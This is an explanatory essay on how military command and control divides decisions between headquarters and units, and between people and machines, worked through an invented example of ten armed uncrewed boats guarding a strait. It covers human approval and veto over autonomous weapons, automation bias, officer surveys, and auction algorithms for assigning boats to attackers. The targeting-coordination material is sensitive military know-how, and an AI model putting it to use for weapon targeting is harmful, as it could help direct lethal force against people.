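# Centralised and decentralised machine decision-making in military command and control

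## What command and control are, and what it means to centralise them

Command and control is the military term for how a commander directs forces. It covers the commander's authority and the staff work, orders and communications that turn a decision into movement and fire. Armed forces have argued for centuries about how much of this to keep at headquarters and how much to leave to the unit facing the enemy. Software has changed the argument because programs now sort sensor reports, match weapons to targets and, in some weapons, choose what to strike. When headquarters delegates a decision, it may now go to a machine instead of a junior officer.

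In an invented example, ten armed uncrewed boats guard a strait that merchant ships and fishing vessels use day and night. A headquarters ashore directs them, with an admiral in charge and an officer on watch. All information from the boats and all instructions to them travel over a radio link that can be slow and that an enemy can jam.

### One order, three terms

Command is the authority to set aims, assign forces and accept risk, together with responsibility for the result. The admiral exercises command by ordering the force to keep the strait open to merchant shipping until Friday, assigning all ten boats to the task, and accepting the risk of losing some of them in order to avoid sinking a fishing vessel by mistake. If a boat sinks a fishing vessel anyway, the admiral is responsible.

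On Tuesday night the watch officer notices a gap in the patrol line, sends boat 4 two miles north and slows boat 7 to save fuel. The officer is exercising control, which means directing and adjusting forces so that they carry out what command has decided. The aim of the operation stays the same, and the watch officer has no authority to change it.

A decision right is narrower than either. It is the authority to make a given kind of decision without asking anyone else. The admiral's order does not specify whether the watch officer may authorise a warning shot or someone must wake the admiral first, whether the software on boat 4 may change course to avoid a collision, or whether it may fire. Each of these rights can have a different holder. To centralise is to hold decision rights at headquarters, and to decentralise is to give them to the units that act. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026)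 describe the two poles this way in *Meaningful Human Command* and observe that armed forces almost always work somewhere between them. Calling a force "centralised" is therefore shorthand, and it helps to ask which rights headquarters has kept.

Commanders remain responsible when they delegate a decision right. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations*, they can delegate only authority they hold, can change the conditions later, and should identify the decisions they are keeping. The subordinate remains responsible to them for the task. NATO also describes command as "an intrinsically deliberate, human activity" that carries personal accountability. A machine cannot hold command under that description, whatever decision rights people build into it.

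"Control" is harder to define than "command". Coleman, who led the US Air Force's command-and-control wing, uses it in *Distributed Control* (2023) to mean telling forces what to do, which a staff can do on the commander's behalf. NATO defines it as an authority. So does the U.S. Air Force's *Command and Control* (2025), which notes that airmen commonly say "control" when they mean a radar aircraft directing fighters, and classes that activity as "battle management" instead. The watch officer moving boat 4 is exercising control in Coleman's sense. The difference matters when somebody promises to keep a weapon "under human control", since the promise could mean that a person is directing it or only that a person has the authority to.

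### Detailed orders and mission command

A general who can see the whole battlefield has good reason to direct the fighting in detail. Miller's *Mission Command in a Multi-Domain Littoral Environment* summarises the political scientist Stephen Biddle's account of how that reason weakened. Armies of the early nineteenth century fought in formations so dense that senior commanders could watch most of the battle. By the end of the First World War, longer-ranged and faster-firing weapons had scattered soldiers so widely that even junior officers struggled to see their own men or make themselves heard. Orders from the rear could now arrive after the situation had changed.

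The Prussian army had by then been working on an alternative for decades. Its defeat by Napoleon in 1806 set off a long reform of its officer corps, and in December 1858 a royal cabinet order warned superiors against intervening too early in their subordinates' work. Helmuth von Moltke, who ran the Prussian general staff in the wars of the 1860s, wanted commanders to work from general directives and think for themselves (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020, *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*). Other officers preferred a standard drill for every attack and feared that discipline would break down under fire if commanders had so much latitude. The reformers' view prevailed in the drill regulations of 1906. Germans called the practice *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics". British and American forces adopted it after the Second World War, and in English it is usually called mission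 command.

Under mission command, a superior states the aim, the reason for it and the limits, and the subordinate chooses the method. Australian doctrine summarises this as "what not how". The core of such an order is the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, meant to guide action when orders no longer fit the situation. The U.S. Air Force divides the limits into restraints (what the subordinate must not do) and constraints (what the subordinate must do).

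In the strait example, a detailed order gives every boat a patrol box, a speed and a reporting time, and requires a call to headquarters before any boat warns another vessel. If two boats break down, their boxes stay empty until someone ashore redraws the plan. A mission order gives the aim, the reason for it and the ban on firing at fishing vessels, and leaves the patrol pattern to whoever is in the strait. It still applies if two boats break down, because it doesn't depend on having all ten. This advantage depends on the subordinate being able to work from a purpose, and whether a machine can do so is a separate problem.

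The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026) lists six principles of mission command: commander's intent, shared understanding, disciplined initiative, mutual trust, the acceptance of prudent risk, and mission-type orders "when appropriate". Disciplined initiative means that subordinates may depart from their assigned task to serve the commander's intent, but may not replace that intent with one they prefer. Other armed forces' lists differ slightly. In a comparison by Hepworth and colleagues, the lists for all five national armies included commander's intent, but New Zealand's did not include mutual trust.

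Historians dispute how consistently the German army followed its own principle. Simonetti and Tripodi write that between the wars its officers had considerable autonomy at every level. David Stahel, whose work Miller cites, doubts that this held in the Second World War. He argues that small units mostly fought under close direction, and that the independence of senior officers often meant going their own way. Marco Sigg's study of three German divisions also found that independent action was the exception at the tactical level, and a German training document of 1944 put departures from orders at about 5 per cent. Independent action had also proved risky in the wars of the 1860s. At Königgrätz in 1866 Prince Frederick Charles attacked early and without authorisation, and came close to disaster before a second Prussian army arrived.

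Miller thinks these doubts seriously damage the general case for decentralisation, since Germany is its original and most influential example. They certainly damage the argument from German success, but they do less damage to Biddle's argument, which rests on what a distant commander can see and how fast an order can travel. Better sensors and radios could weaken that argument regardless of what the Wehrmacht did. Australian doctrine now treats command as a spectrum, with mission command towards one end and "prescriptive command" towards the other, and Miller recommends that soldiers train for both.

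### The air-force formula

Air forces reached their own compromise. Aircraft are scarce and can cross a theatre of war quickly, so a single commander decides where they go and for what purpose, while the crews decide how to fly the mission. The US Air Force summarised this as "centralized control, decentralized execution", a phrase Coleman traces to its 1975 doctrine. Coleman objects that this left out any level of command between headquarters and the cockpit, so if an enemy cut communications between the two, crews could still carry out missions but would have nobody to direct them.

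In 2021 the U.S. Air Force changed the wording to "centralized command, distributed control, and decentralized execution". In its current explanation, centralised command means that one air commander keeps overall responsibility. Under distributed control, that commander may give subordinate commanders the authority to plan, prepare, execute and assess their own operations. Decentralised execution grants less authority, because those who carry out a mission act on their superior's authority and may adapt their tasks but not change the mission's purpose. For example, the officer who leads a large formation of aircraft on a raid does not command the units flying in it. The Air Force adds that recent operations often reduced decentralised execution to prearranged permissions, such as "if this happens, you may do that", and that modern war calls for more latitude.

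In the strait example, the admiral would keep command. An officer on a patrol ship near the boats might have authority to plan and run the operations of five of them whenever the link to shore fails. Each boat would pick its own course around the shipping.

The new wording was still in force in 2026. The Air Force's official summaries of 20 April repeat it, and neither of the publications that set it out is among those that the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) lists as revised on 1 May. Practice has moved less than the vocabulary. The 2025 publication states that centralised control through the theatre's air operations centre remains the preferred method, with distributed control reserved for certain conditions, and the U.S. Air Force still holds that airpower must "be centrally controlled by an Airman". NATO has not followed the change of formula at all: the UK_PLACEHOLDER

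The UK Ministry of Defence's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations*, a short summary of NATO's air doctrine, gives centralised control with decentralised execution as the preferred approach.

### The decision cycle, and where machines enter it

Much of this argument is about time. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described decision-making in combat as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. For example, a boat's radar picks up a contact (observe). An operator or a program works out that it is an unlit skiff heading for a tanker (orient). A person or program chooses to warn it off (decide), and the boat turns towards it and sounds its horn (act). The loop then starts again with the skiff's response. The side that completes the loop faster leaves its opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed.

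Simonetti and Tripodi expect automation to speed up observing, orienting and acting, but argue that deciding will still need a person's judgement. They also recognise that as the other three steps get faster, the human step takes up a larger share of the loop's time, and the temptation to remove it grows.

A person can keep control of the decision in two main ways. Under human approval, often called "human in the loop", the machine proposes an action and carries it out only after a person agrees. Under human veto, often called "human on the loop", the machine acts unless a person stops it in time. The two can look identical on the watch officer's screen while the radio works. Suppose boat 4 identifies the skiff as an attacker, and an enemy then jams the link before the officer responds. Under approval, the boat holds its fire, even if the skiff really is attacking. Under veto, it fires, even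 if the skiff is a fishing vessel, unless its designers have programmed it to treat silence as a refusal. Writers do not always use the two phrases this way. Simonetti and Tripodi, for example, describe their human as "on the loop" but have that person make the decision.

Machines now have three roles in command and control. The first is decision support, software that sorts information or proposes options or targets but leaves the formal decision to a person. Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends nothing and only merges many sensor feeds into one picture for commanders, and point out that even this can influence what they decide. At the headquarters ashore, such software might rank the vessels in the strait by how suspicious their movements look.

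Battle management comes next. It means directing weapons, sensors and supporting units during an operation, within the orders and the level of risk that a commander has set. For example, a program might send boat 3 to inspect a suspicious vessel and move boat 5 to cover the gap. Coleman wants future battle management systems to need fewer people and less human input but still include human decision-making.

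The most commonly cited definition of an autonomous weapon, from a 2023 US Department of Defense directive, is a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A boat that fires unless the watch officer objects meets this definition, because it can fire without any further action from the officer.

None of this settles where decisions should be made, because a good link can bring every boat's radar picture to headquarters without transferring any decision rights. The Mitchell Institute's July 2026 paper *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment* recommends sharing information tightly across the force while leaving judgement to subordinate commanders. Where a decision is made also doesn't determine whether a person or a machine makes it. A program ashore could assign targets to all ten boats, which would be centralised and automatic, or an officer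 on a patrol ship in the strait could approve each shot, which would be decentralised and human. Together, the two choices give four basic structures. For each kind of decision, the admiral has to choose first whether it belongs ashore or in the strait, and then whether a person or a machine should make it.

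## Four ways of dividing decisions between people and machines

A single decision, such as whether boat 4 fires a warning shot, has one holder at a time. A force makes thousands of decisions, some at headquarters ashore and some in units at sea, so a description of it must cover who decides in each place. Either people or machines can decide at headquarters, and either can decide in the units, which gives four pure types. "Machines decide at headquarters" means only that software holds decision rights there, and a person remains in command in all four types.

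A type describes how a force handles one kind of decision, so the same equipment can belong to more than one type. For example, the MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone, can fly on autopilot and adjust its height and speed for terrain and weather, while people choose its targets (Lushenko, 2023, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*). The two decisions that matter most for the boats in the strait are which boat goes to a suspicious vessel and whether that boat fires.

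### The four types in the strait

Suppose radar again picks up an unlit skiff heading for a tanker. In an all-human force, the watch officer ashore sends boat 4, and an operator on a patrol ship in the strait steers it by remote control and decides whether to fire. The Reaper's targeting belongs in this category. The arrangement needs enough operators to watch ten boats day and night, and a link good enough to show them what the boats' sensors detect.

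With people at headquarters and machines at the units, the watch officer still sends boat 4, but the boat's software identifies the skiff and applies firing rules that the admiral approved in advance. Lushenko's example is the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a pilotless US Air Force aircraft that he says can identify, track and attack targets without human oversight. In the strait, this type leaves a person the routine decision of where to send a boat and automates the graver decision of whether to fire.

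In the reverse arrangement, machines at headquarters assign the tasks and people at the units decide how to carry them out. A program ashore assigns the skiff to boat 4 because that boat is close and has fuel, and the operator on the patrol ship decides how to approach and whether to shoot. By 2022, Ukraine's forces had reportedly taken significant steps towards letting computers allocate targets (Sparrow and Henschke, *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, 2023). A gun crew under such a system still holds a decision right if it may refuse a target or wait for a clearer view of it, but not if it only loads and fires on cue.

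When machines make both the central and the local decisions, the program ashore sends boat 4 and the boat's software decides whether to fire. The admiral who set the aim and the rules may not be supervising at the time. The fullest version of this type is hypothetical. The philosophers Sparrow and Henschke imagine a force of people and robots commanded by the AI equivalent of a general. In 2023 they judged such a machine not yet feasible, because military simulations did not represent weapons, units and terrain accurately enough to train it. If it became feasible, they would still expect civilian leaders to set its war aims.

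Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, has published a similar fourfold scheme, but it separates tactical decisions, about a particular fight, from strategic ones, about the aims and conduct of a war. It then divides each kind by whether a person or a machine has oversight. The watch officer's choice of boat is central, because it happens at headquarters, but it is tactical in Lushenko's sense, so his scheme is little help in deciding what to keep ashore. It is useful for reading the surveys described below, which follow his categories.

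### Human command with machine control

In *Mosaic Warfare*, Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) proposed a headquarters in which a person commands and software does most of the controlling. They wrote the paper at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a US defence research institute, with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that devised the mosaic concept.

The concept would replace some large, multipurpose ships and aircraft with many smaller units that each do one or two things. For example, a frigate and several uncrewed vessels might replace three destroyers. A commander can combine small units in many more ways, and an enemy has more trouble predicting what the force will do next, but the force is also much harder for a human staff to run.

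Clark and colleagues doubt that mission command, as armed forces practise it now, can solve that problem. A junior officer who loses contact with headquarters has no planning staff, and may decide badly or fall back on habits and textbook tactics that an enemy can predict. Clark and colleagues propose giving the officer software that does the staff's work.

In the strait, the admiral would start by entering two tasks, escorting a tanker and inspecting an unknown vessel near the northern shore, along with an estimate of the enemy's strength. The software lists the boats it can reach, say eight of the ten, and the admiral makes six of them available. Each boat then returns a "bid", a set of data on its position, condition and what it can contribute. The software simulates many combinations and proposes one or more plans. Each plan names the boats for each task (the "force package"), their tactics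 and their movements. The admiral picks one, or changes the tasks and runs the software again. Staff officers would issue the orders at first, and the software might do so later. Clark and colleagues compare the process to a ride-hailing app matching cars to passengers.

The design also changes who reports to whom. Armed forces usually settle the chain of command first and then try to build a communications network to support it. Clark and colleagues reverse this order in what they call "context-centric C3" (command, control and communications), which gives each commander the forces that he or she can reach. If jamming cuts off the northern half of the strait, the software might put boats 1 to 4 under the officer on the patrol ship and leave the other six with the admiral. It would keep related tasks under one commander, since two commanders who cannot communicate may set conflicting priorities.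 Until the link returned, the software in each group would use its own sensors and a predictive model to estimate what the other group was doing.

Another study of mosaic warfare, from the Hudson Institute, proposes that command go to the best-connected point in the network that has a qualified person at it. That condition is hard to meet with a force of uncrewed boats. If the patrol ship goes home to refuel, nobody in the northern half of the strait is qualified to take over, however the network is rearranged. The admiral would have to keep people forward, which would give up some of the saving expected from uncrewed boats.

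The design doesn't match any one of the four types. The admiral sets the aims, software works out the assignments, and each boat acts on its own once it has a task. Clark and colleagues contrast their design with a system that decides what needs doing, writes its own orders and approves its own plan.

The person's real authority inside that limit depends on how much time and understanding he or she has. Boats may move, lose contact or sink while the admiral studies the proposals, and every new run of the software takes more time. Clark and colleagues accept this delay because they expect it to be much shorter than that of traditional planning. The software may also propose plans no human staff would think of, which they consider an advantage because the enemy won't expect them either. An admiral will find these plans the hardest to judge, and machine-learning predictions are difficult to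 trace back to the data behind them. The designers therefore want the software to explain each plan, for instance with a diagram of the movements and radio links the plan needs.

### Centaurs and minotaurs

The analyst Paul Scharre gave the name "centaur warfighting" to teams in which a person directs machines, after the mythical creature with a human head and torso on a horse's body. He argues for such teams because he thinks machines respond faster and handle more data, while people cope better with surprises and moral dilemmas. Sparrow and Henschke argue that many teams will instead be "minotaurs", in which a machine directs people, after the mythical creature with a bull's head on a man's body.

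Sparrow and Henschke argue that an officer's job is often easier to automate than a soldier's, because software has improved at ranking targets and planning routes faster than robots have improved at crossing rubble or loading guns. They point to Amazon's warehouses, where algorithms determine where goods are stored and workers follow instructions on a handheld device to fetch them. They expect a similar division of work at sea, with crews loading weapons and servicing engines while software chooses routes and targets.

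This reasoning applies only partly to the strait. Machines can cross open water more easily than a ruined street, and the boats have no crews to direct. The people software could direct are the mechanics who refuel and rearm the boats on the pier. If a program tells them which boat to service next, they are part of a minotaur, while the watch officer directing the same boats from a desk is the head of a centaur. Sparrow and Henschke concede that the contrast is overdrawn and that whether a team is a minotaur or a centaur depends on where one draws its boundary. For example, a squad led by an AI is a minotaur, but the human officer above the AI is directing a machine, as in a centaur.

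A team can also change from one kind to the other without anyone ordering it. The US Army has been developing a headset that shows soldiers tactical data, and has asked industry for AI that detects targets and helps plan missions. Sparrow and Henschke think such advice will eventually have the force of orders. A soldier who overrules a system with a better view of the battle puts comrades at risk, and may be wrong to do so.

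Sparrow and Henschke find the moral case for minotaurs strong, because such teams may win battles and lose fewer of their own people, including to friendly fire. They consider the Kantian objection that a machine cannot respect people as ends in themselves, and the republican objection that a machine's power over people is arbitrary because it cannot take part in giving and asking for reasons. They reply that human officers also send soldiers to their deaths, sometimes for purposes they could not justify to those soldiers. This reply weakens both objections but does not defeat them, because an officer can at least be asked for a reason afterwards. Sparrow and Henschke themselves still sense something wrong in giving a machine that authority.

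*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) also criticises the centaur, but for a different reason. A centaur's body is part of the creature, so the image encourages people to trust a machine as they trust an extension of themselves. It leaves out the machine's ability to carry out processes on its own, and the duty of those in charge to handle it with judgement and care. The paper proposes thinking of people as handlers instead. This better describes the officer who sends boat 4 after a skiff and then loses sight of it. The officer doesn't steer the boat, and the most useful judgement may be not to send it.

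In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about these arrangements. He randomly assigned each officer to one of four scenarios, which varied the level of decision and the kind of oversight, or to a baseline that specified neither. The officers rated their trust in the technology and support for it from one to five. Trust was 18.8 per cent lower than the baseline when a machine oversaw strategic decisions, and 10.5 per cent lower when a person did. Minotaur warfare, which in his scheme means tactical decisions under machine oversight, had the most support, about 6.5 per cent above the baseline. Officers supported it more than they trusted it, and Lushenko suggests that they feel obliged to accept a way of fighting that goes against their preferences. He used a convenience sample, which doesn't represent the US military as a whole.

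Lushenko and Sparrow examined the assumption that younger soldiers think differently in a study of US cadets, *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024). The study uses a typology of military AI so that researchers can test how its separate attributes affect people's attitudes. Lushenko summarised the result in a podcast with both philosophers, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*. He said that cadets can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they already trust AI for strategic decisions. He added that cadets may be as much newcomers to digital technology as natives of it. Sparrow warned in the same conversation against deferring to people who grew up with a technology, because familiarity may make them less critical of it.

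In a later analysis, *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a system at once to separate their effects on trust. Officers at the two war colleges trusted AI in strategic deliberations more when it had a non-lethal purpose, greater precision, some human control and international oversight. All these surveys record opinions about systems described on paper. An officer who values human control in a questionnaire may still approve a program's proposals with little scrutiny when tired.

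### Cases that strain the scheme

Suppose the watch officer approves 200 proposals in one night without reading any of them. The rules require human approval, so a person formally makes each decision. Sparrow and Henschke would still call the team a minotaur, because the person is unlikely to contradict the machine. They suspect that this is already true of C-RAM, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, although US doctrine requires an operator to authorise its engagements. Scharre had used the same gun as a model centaur. Sparrow and Henschke base their suspicion on general research into automation bias, people's tendency to trust a usually reliable machine too much, and not on records of what C-RAM operators do. Players in the mosaic wargames also tended to accept the software's proposals without much question, though Clark and colleagues attribute this to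 the simplified software used in the game.

A perfect approval rate doesn't prove that the officer has stopped deciding, because the program may have been right all 200 times. The admiral could test whether the officer would reject a bad proposal by including some deliberately bad ones in an exercise and counting the rejections. If the officer rejects none, the program is making the decision, and the force belongs among those with machines at headquarters, regardless of its rules. The officer's click still matters if the link fails, because boat 4 won't fire without it.

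A more careful officer can also have less say than the rules suggest. Suppose the program shows the officer only three of the 40 vessels in the strait, and offers only a warning or a shot as a response to each. The officer studies all three and chooses well, but never sees the real attacker or gets the option of sending a boat for a closer look. An essay in E-International Relations (2022) describes decisions as the outputs of processes instead of single moments. It compares the process to a recipe, where using chilli powder in place of nutmeg changes the dinner before anyone eats it. People may likewise give up much of their control at an earlier step, even if a person makes the final choice.

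Military planning already spreads decisions out in this way. US Army and Marine Corps planners identify "decision points", moments when they expect the commander will have to make a choice. They list the possible actions, and the conditions for each, in a table. During the operation, staff compare events with the table. If software took over that comparison, it would influence when the commander faced a choice and what the choice appeared to be about, but the commander would still make it.

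Human staffs also narrow options, and admirals do not look at every radar contact themselves. Clark and colleagues would add that software can examine far more combinations than a staff can, so the admiral may end up with a wider choice. The objection to software must therefore be that the admiral cannot find out what it removed, or cannot get it back, not that it filters at all. In the mosaic design the admiral can change the tasks and ask for new plans, but that helps only if the admiral suspects that something is missing.

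The fourfold scheme still works in this case if one applies it to each step separately. In the strait there are at least four steps: which vessels to list, which responses to offer, which response to choose, and when to carry it out. A single label, such as "human approval", does not distinguish a force in which software decides the first two and a person decides the others from one in which people decide all four.

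The scheme is harder to apply when every unit carries the same software. Clark and colleagues briefly mention a control system "distributed to each element" of the force. Suppose all ten boats run identical copies of one model, and each decides for itself whether a vessel is hostile. No boat asks headquarters for permission, so the decision rights are decentralised. But whoever trained, approved and installed the model set one decision rule in advance for all ten.

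The copies vary only in what reaches them, such as radar returns, fuel levels and the position of nearby ships, so they will act alike when their situations match. Ten lieutenants with the same orders would respond differently even to the same situation, because their experience differs. One might be cautious around fishing boats and another quick to see a threat. The copies' behaviour is closer to the standard drill that some Prussian officers wanted for every attack than to the independent judgement that the reformers hoped for.

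Because the boats all use the same model, boat 3 can predict boat 5's next move fairly well while the link is down by running its own copy of the model as if it were in boat 5's place. The mosaic design relies on this kind of prediction between separated groups. But the copies also share their errors, and an enemy who provokes one boat a few times and watches how it reacts learns something about the other nine. Clark and colleagues criticise junior officers who fall back on habit for the same predictability.

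The admiral therefore needs to know how many separately formed rules are in use in the strait and who can change them, as well as where each decision is made and whether a person or a machine makes it. If headquarters can send all ten boats a new model overnight, it still has a powerful way to direct them centrally, even though it doesn't approve individual shots. When jamming cuts the link, the boats keep applying the last version they received, and nobody ashore can correct it.

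## Speed and coordination: what local decisions gain and lose

The usual argument for letting boat 4 decide for itself is speed. The boat has a better view of the skiff than anyone ashore, the argument goes, and a force loses fights if it takes time to send that view to headquarters and wait for an order. So the boat should decide, and since nobody is aboard, its software must decide. Each of these premises holds in some conditions and fails in others. Even where they all hold, the argument concerns only one boat and one skiff, and ten boats that decide separately can get in each other's way.

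### The argument from delay

Boat 4 has the better view of a single vessel. Its camera may show nets on the skiff's deck when the link is too slow to carry the video ashore. But the boat has no view of nine more skiffs behind the headland, and its software has no record that a fishing cooperative told headquarters to expect an unlit boat that night. The watch officer has a poorer picture of each vessel but a better one of the whole strait. Identifying the skiff depends mostly on close detail like the boat's, while deciding whether it justifies pulling boat 4 out of the patrol line depends on the officer's wider picture.

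An earlier American concept, network-centric warfare, relied on senior commanders who could see and communicate across a whole theatre of war. Clark and colleagues expect enemies to prevent this by jamming radios and attacking sensors. If they are right, local knowledge will be more useful in war than it appears in peacetime exercises, although the same attacks would also reduce what the boats know about one another.

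Headquarters adds four delays: sending the report, waiting in a queue until someone looks at it, deciding, and returning the order. The table gives invented but plausible figures, in seconds, for an attacker moving at 20 metres a second (about 39 knots).

| Who decides | Sending | Queueing | Deciding | Returning | Total | Attacker covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch officer ashore | 1 | 12 | 6 | 1 | 20 | 400 m |
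| Operator on the patrol ship, watching only boat 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 160 m |
| Program ashore | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 80 m |
| Program on boat 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 40 m |

The attacker covers 400 metres during the officer's 20-second cycle and 40 metres during the boat's 2-second one. The two cycles differ both in where the decision is made and in whether an officer or a program makes it. Of the 360-metre difference, 320 metres come from replacing the officer with a program, and only 40 from moving the program from the shore to the boat. Moving the program would make a bigger difference if the link were slower. If each message took 5 seconds, the program ashore would need 12 seconds, and the attacker would cover 240 metres.

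Queueing deserves the most attention because the delay grows as contacts arrive faster. In the simplest standard model of a queue, contacts arrive at random and the officer's decision time varies randomly around an average of 6 seconds. The average wait is then 6 × ρ / (1 − ρ) seconds, where ρ is the share of the time that the officer is busy. One contact every 9 seconds keeps the officer busy two-thirds of the time and produces the 12-second wait in the table. One every 7 seconds raises the wait to 36 seconds. Ten boats that each handle their own contacts avoid this queue, but a program ashore with enough computing power avoids it too.

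Whether the lost metres matter depends on how much room the force has. Suppose an attacker must come within 100 metres of a tanker to damage it. If a boat beside the tanker recognises the attacker at 3,000 metres, the attacker needs another 145 seconds to come within range, so headquarters can take 20 seconds to send an order and the boat still has about two minutes to act. If the boat recognises the attacker only at 500 metres, the order arrives just as the attacker comes within range. The delay can also help, because 20 seconds of watching may show that the approaching skiff is heading for a net buoy and not the tanker.

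*Cyber C2* (Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) summarises a similar but more general argument by David Alberts and Richard Hayes, two influential writers on command and control. Central decisions and advance planning suit stable situations, they argue, but the usual controls get in the way when situations change quickly. Alberts and Hayes add that the choice also depends on how familiar the problem is and how well the force can get the information it needs. In the strait, both kinds of situation occur on the same night. Headquarters can keep control of the tanker timetable, which changes over days, but an attacker's final run lasts seconds.

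### Ten boats and ten attackers

Now suppose ten attackers appear together, and each of ten boats can engage one of them but picks its target at random without telling the others. The chance that one boat passes over a given attacker is 0.9, and the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. On average, about 3.5 attackers go unengaged while some boats double up on others. A central program that gives each boat a different target leaves none unengaged. With a hundred boats and a hundred attackers, random choice would leave about 37 unengaged, a slightly larger share.

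A sensible-looking rule for choosing targets can do worse than picking at random. If ten boats face ten attackers and every boat runs the same model, which ranks the same attacker as the most dangerous, all ten boats go after that one and the other nine get through. Sending each boat to the nearest attacker works well if the attackers are spread out but badly if they arrive close together.

The boats have time to correct their mistakes, because at 2 seconds a decision they can choose ten times before the officer's first order arrives. Suppose that after the random first choice, all but one of the boats on any target chosen by more than one boat choose again among the free attackers. Three or four boats then choose among the same number of attackers, and on average about one attacker is still free after 4 seconds. A few more rounds would cover nearly all of them. This works only if each boat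 can find out what the others have chosen and the boats have a way to decide which one switches target.

### Coordinating without a centre

The simplest solution is for the admiral to divide the strait into ten sectors in advance and have each boat engage whatever enters its own. The boats need no messages during the fight, and no two engage the same attacker. But if each of the ten attackers enters a sector at random, about 3.5 go unengaged on average, because some sectors receive more than one attacker and others none. An enemy who knows the boundaries can send all ten through one sector, where a single boat faces them while nine wait. Fixed sectors suit threats that arrive one at a time or spread evenly, but they fail when attackers concentrate or a boat breaks down.

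An auction lets the boats divide the targets among themselves after seeing them. The mathematician Dimitri Bertsekas proposed the method in 1979 for matching people to jobs or machines to tasks. With three boats and three attackers, for example, each boat might score from 0 to 10 how well it could stop each attacker.

| | Attacker A | Attacker B | Attacker C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat 1 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
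| Boat 2 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Boat 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Every boat scores highest against A, so boats choosing separately would all chase A. In the auction, the boats keep track of a number for each attacker, called its price, which starts at zero. A boat without a target subtracts each attacker's price from its score against that attacker and bids for the attacker with the highest remainder. The bid raises that attacker's price by the gap between the boat's best and second-best remainders, plus a small fixed increment, here 0.25.

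1. Boat 1 has remainders of 9, 7 and 2. It takes A and raises the price of A to 2.25.
2. Boat 2 has remainders of 5.75 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. It takes A from boat 1 and raises the price to 5.25.
3. Boat 1 now has remainders of 3.75 for A, 7 for B and 2 for C. It takes B and raises the price of B to 3.5.
4. Boat 3 has remainders of 1.75 for A, 2.5 for B and 5 for C. It takes C, and the auction ends because every boat has a target.

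The three pairs' scores add up to 20, the highest possible total. If boat 1 had kept A, its own best target, the total would have been at most 17.

The fixed increment prevents deadlock. Two boats that rate two attackers equally could otherwise take them from each other forever without raising a price. The increment drives up the price of a contested attacker until some boat turns to one that nobody has bid for. Bertsekas shows in *Auction Algorithms* that the final total falls short of the best possible by at most the number of boats times the increment. If the scores are whole numbers, ten boats with an increment below 0.1 will find the best assignment.

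A small increment slows the auction because prices rise in smaller steps. Bertsekas (2023), in *New Auction Algorithms for the Assignment Problem and Extensions*, calls the resulting contests "price wars". The standard remedy is to run the auction first with a large increment, then repeat it with smaller ones, starting each time from the prices already reached. Radio delay also slows the auction. If each bid takes half a second to reach the other boats, the four bids above take 2 seconds. Each boat also needs 2 seconds to assess its situation, so the total is 4 seconds, the same as for the program ashore. Boats can save time by bidding simultaneously, but ten boats with many attackers in dispute could still lose much of their speed advantage.

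Bertsekas and David Castañón proved that the method tolerates late messages, so a boat can bid on outdated prices without spoiling the result. A lost message is more serious, because if boat 1 never learns that boat 2 has outbid it, both go after A and nobody takes B. The auction also depends on accurate scores. A boat with a faulty sensor may win a target it cannot stop, and an enemy who can forge bids may draw boats away from a real attacker.

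Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, compared six ways of dividing tasks among robots without a central controller. In the main simulations, four robots had to visit ten fixed points on a grid, with 500 different layouts under each of 25 communication conditions, 24 of which involved message loss. In one of the best methods, each robot solves the whole assignment problem from its own information and does the tasks that its solution assigns to it. Identical software is an advantage here, because robots with the same information then reach the same solution without negotiating. In another good method, which is evolutionary, each robot keeps a collection of complete team plans, varies them and retains the better ones.

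When messages went missing, the longest route any robot travelled averaged 24.49 steps with the evolutionary method, the shortest result, and 24.78 with robots that solved the whole problem themselves. But even when every message arrived, the evolutionary method needed 1.346 seconds of computing to settle a plan, while the robots solving the whole problem themselves needed less than 0.005 seconds. On boat 4, the evolutionary method would take up two-thirds of a 2-second cycle. When tasks were divided up before the robots set off, the evolutionary method and an auction-based one also stopped producing workable or stable plans in some conditions as communication got worse. The simulated targets stood still and did not shoot, so a robot that visited a point twice wasted only travel, but a boat that repeats a task already covered may let an attacker through.

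Planning further ahead can make the problem worse. In *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026), robots claimed several future tasks at once. When messages were lost, their teammates had outdated claims, and with some methods the robots travelled the least total distance when each planned only two tasks ahead. A method in which each robot predicts its teammates' plans kept benefiting from longer plans. This suggests that the boats should claim only the next attacker or two unless they can predict one another well.

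Reported combat use began with much smaller groups. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units used software from the company Swarmer, typically with three drones and at most eight. People chose the area and gave the command to attack, and the drones worked out among themselves which would drop its bombs and when. One unit had used the software more than a hundred times, which is good evidence that soldiers found it practical, but not that the drones did better than three pilots talking by radio. Coordinating three drones against one position is also far easier than assigning ten boats to ten attackers.

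### What theorists have proved about teams

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied the general problem in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). They defined a team as a group whose members share one goal but have different information. Each member needs a rule for turning observations into an action, and the task is to find the set of rules with the best expected result for the team. If sharing information takes no time or resources, it cannot make the best expected result worse, because members can ignore what they receive. Marschak and Radner showed that the size of the benefit of sharing depends on how much one member's best action depends on what the others do.

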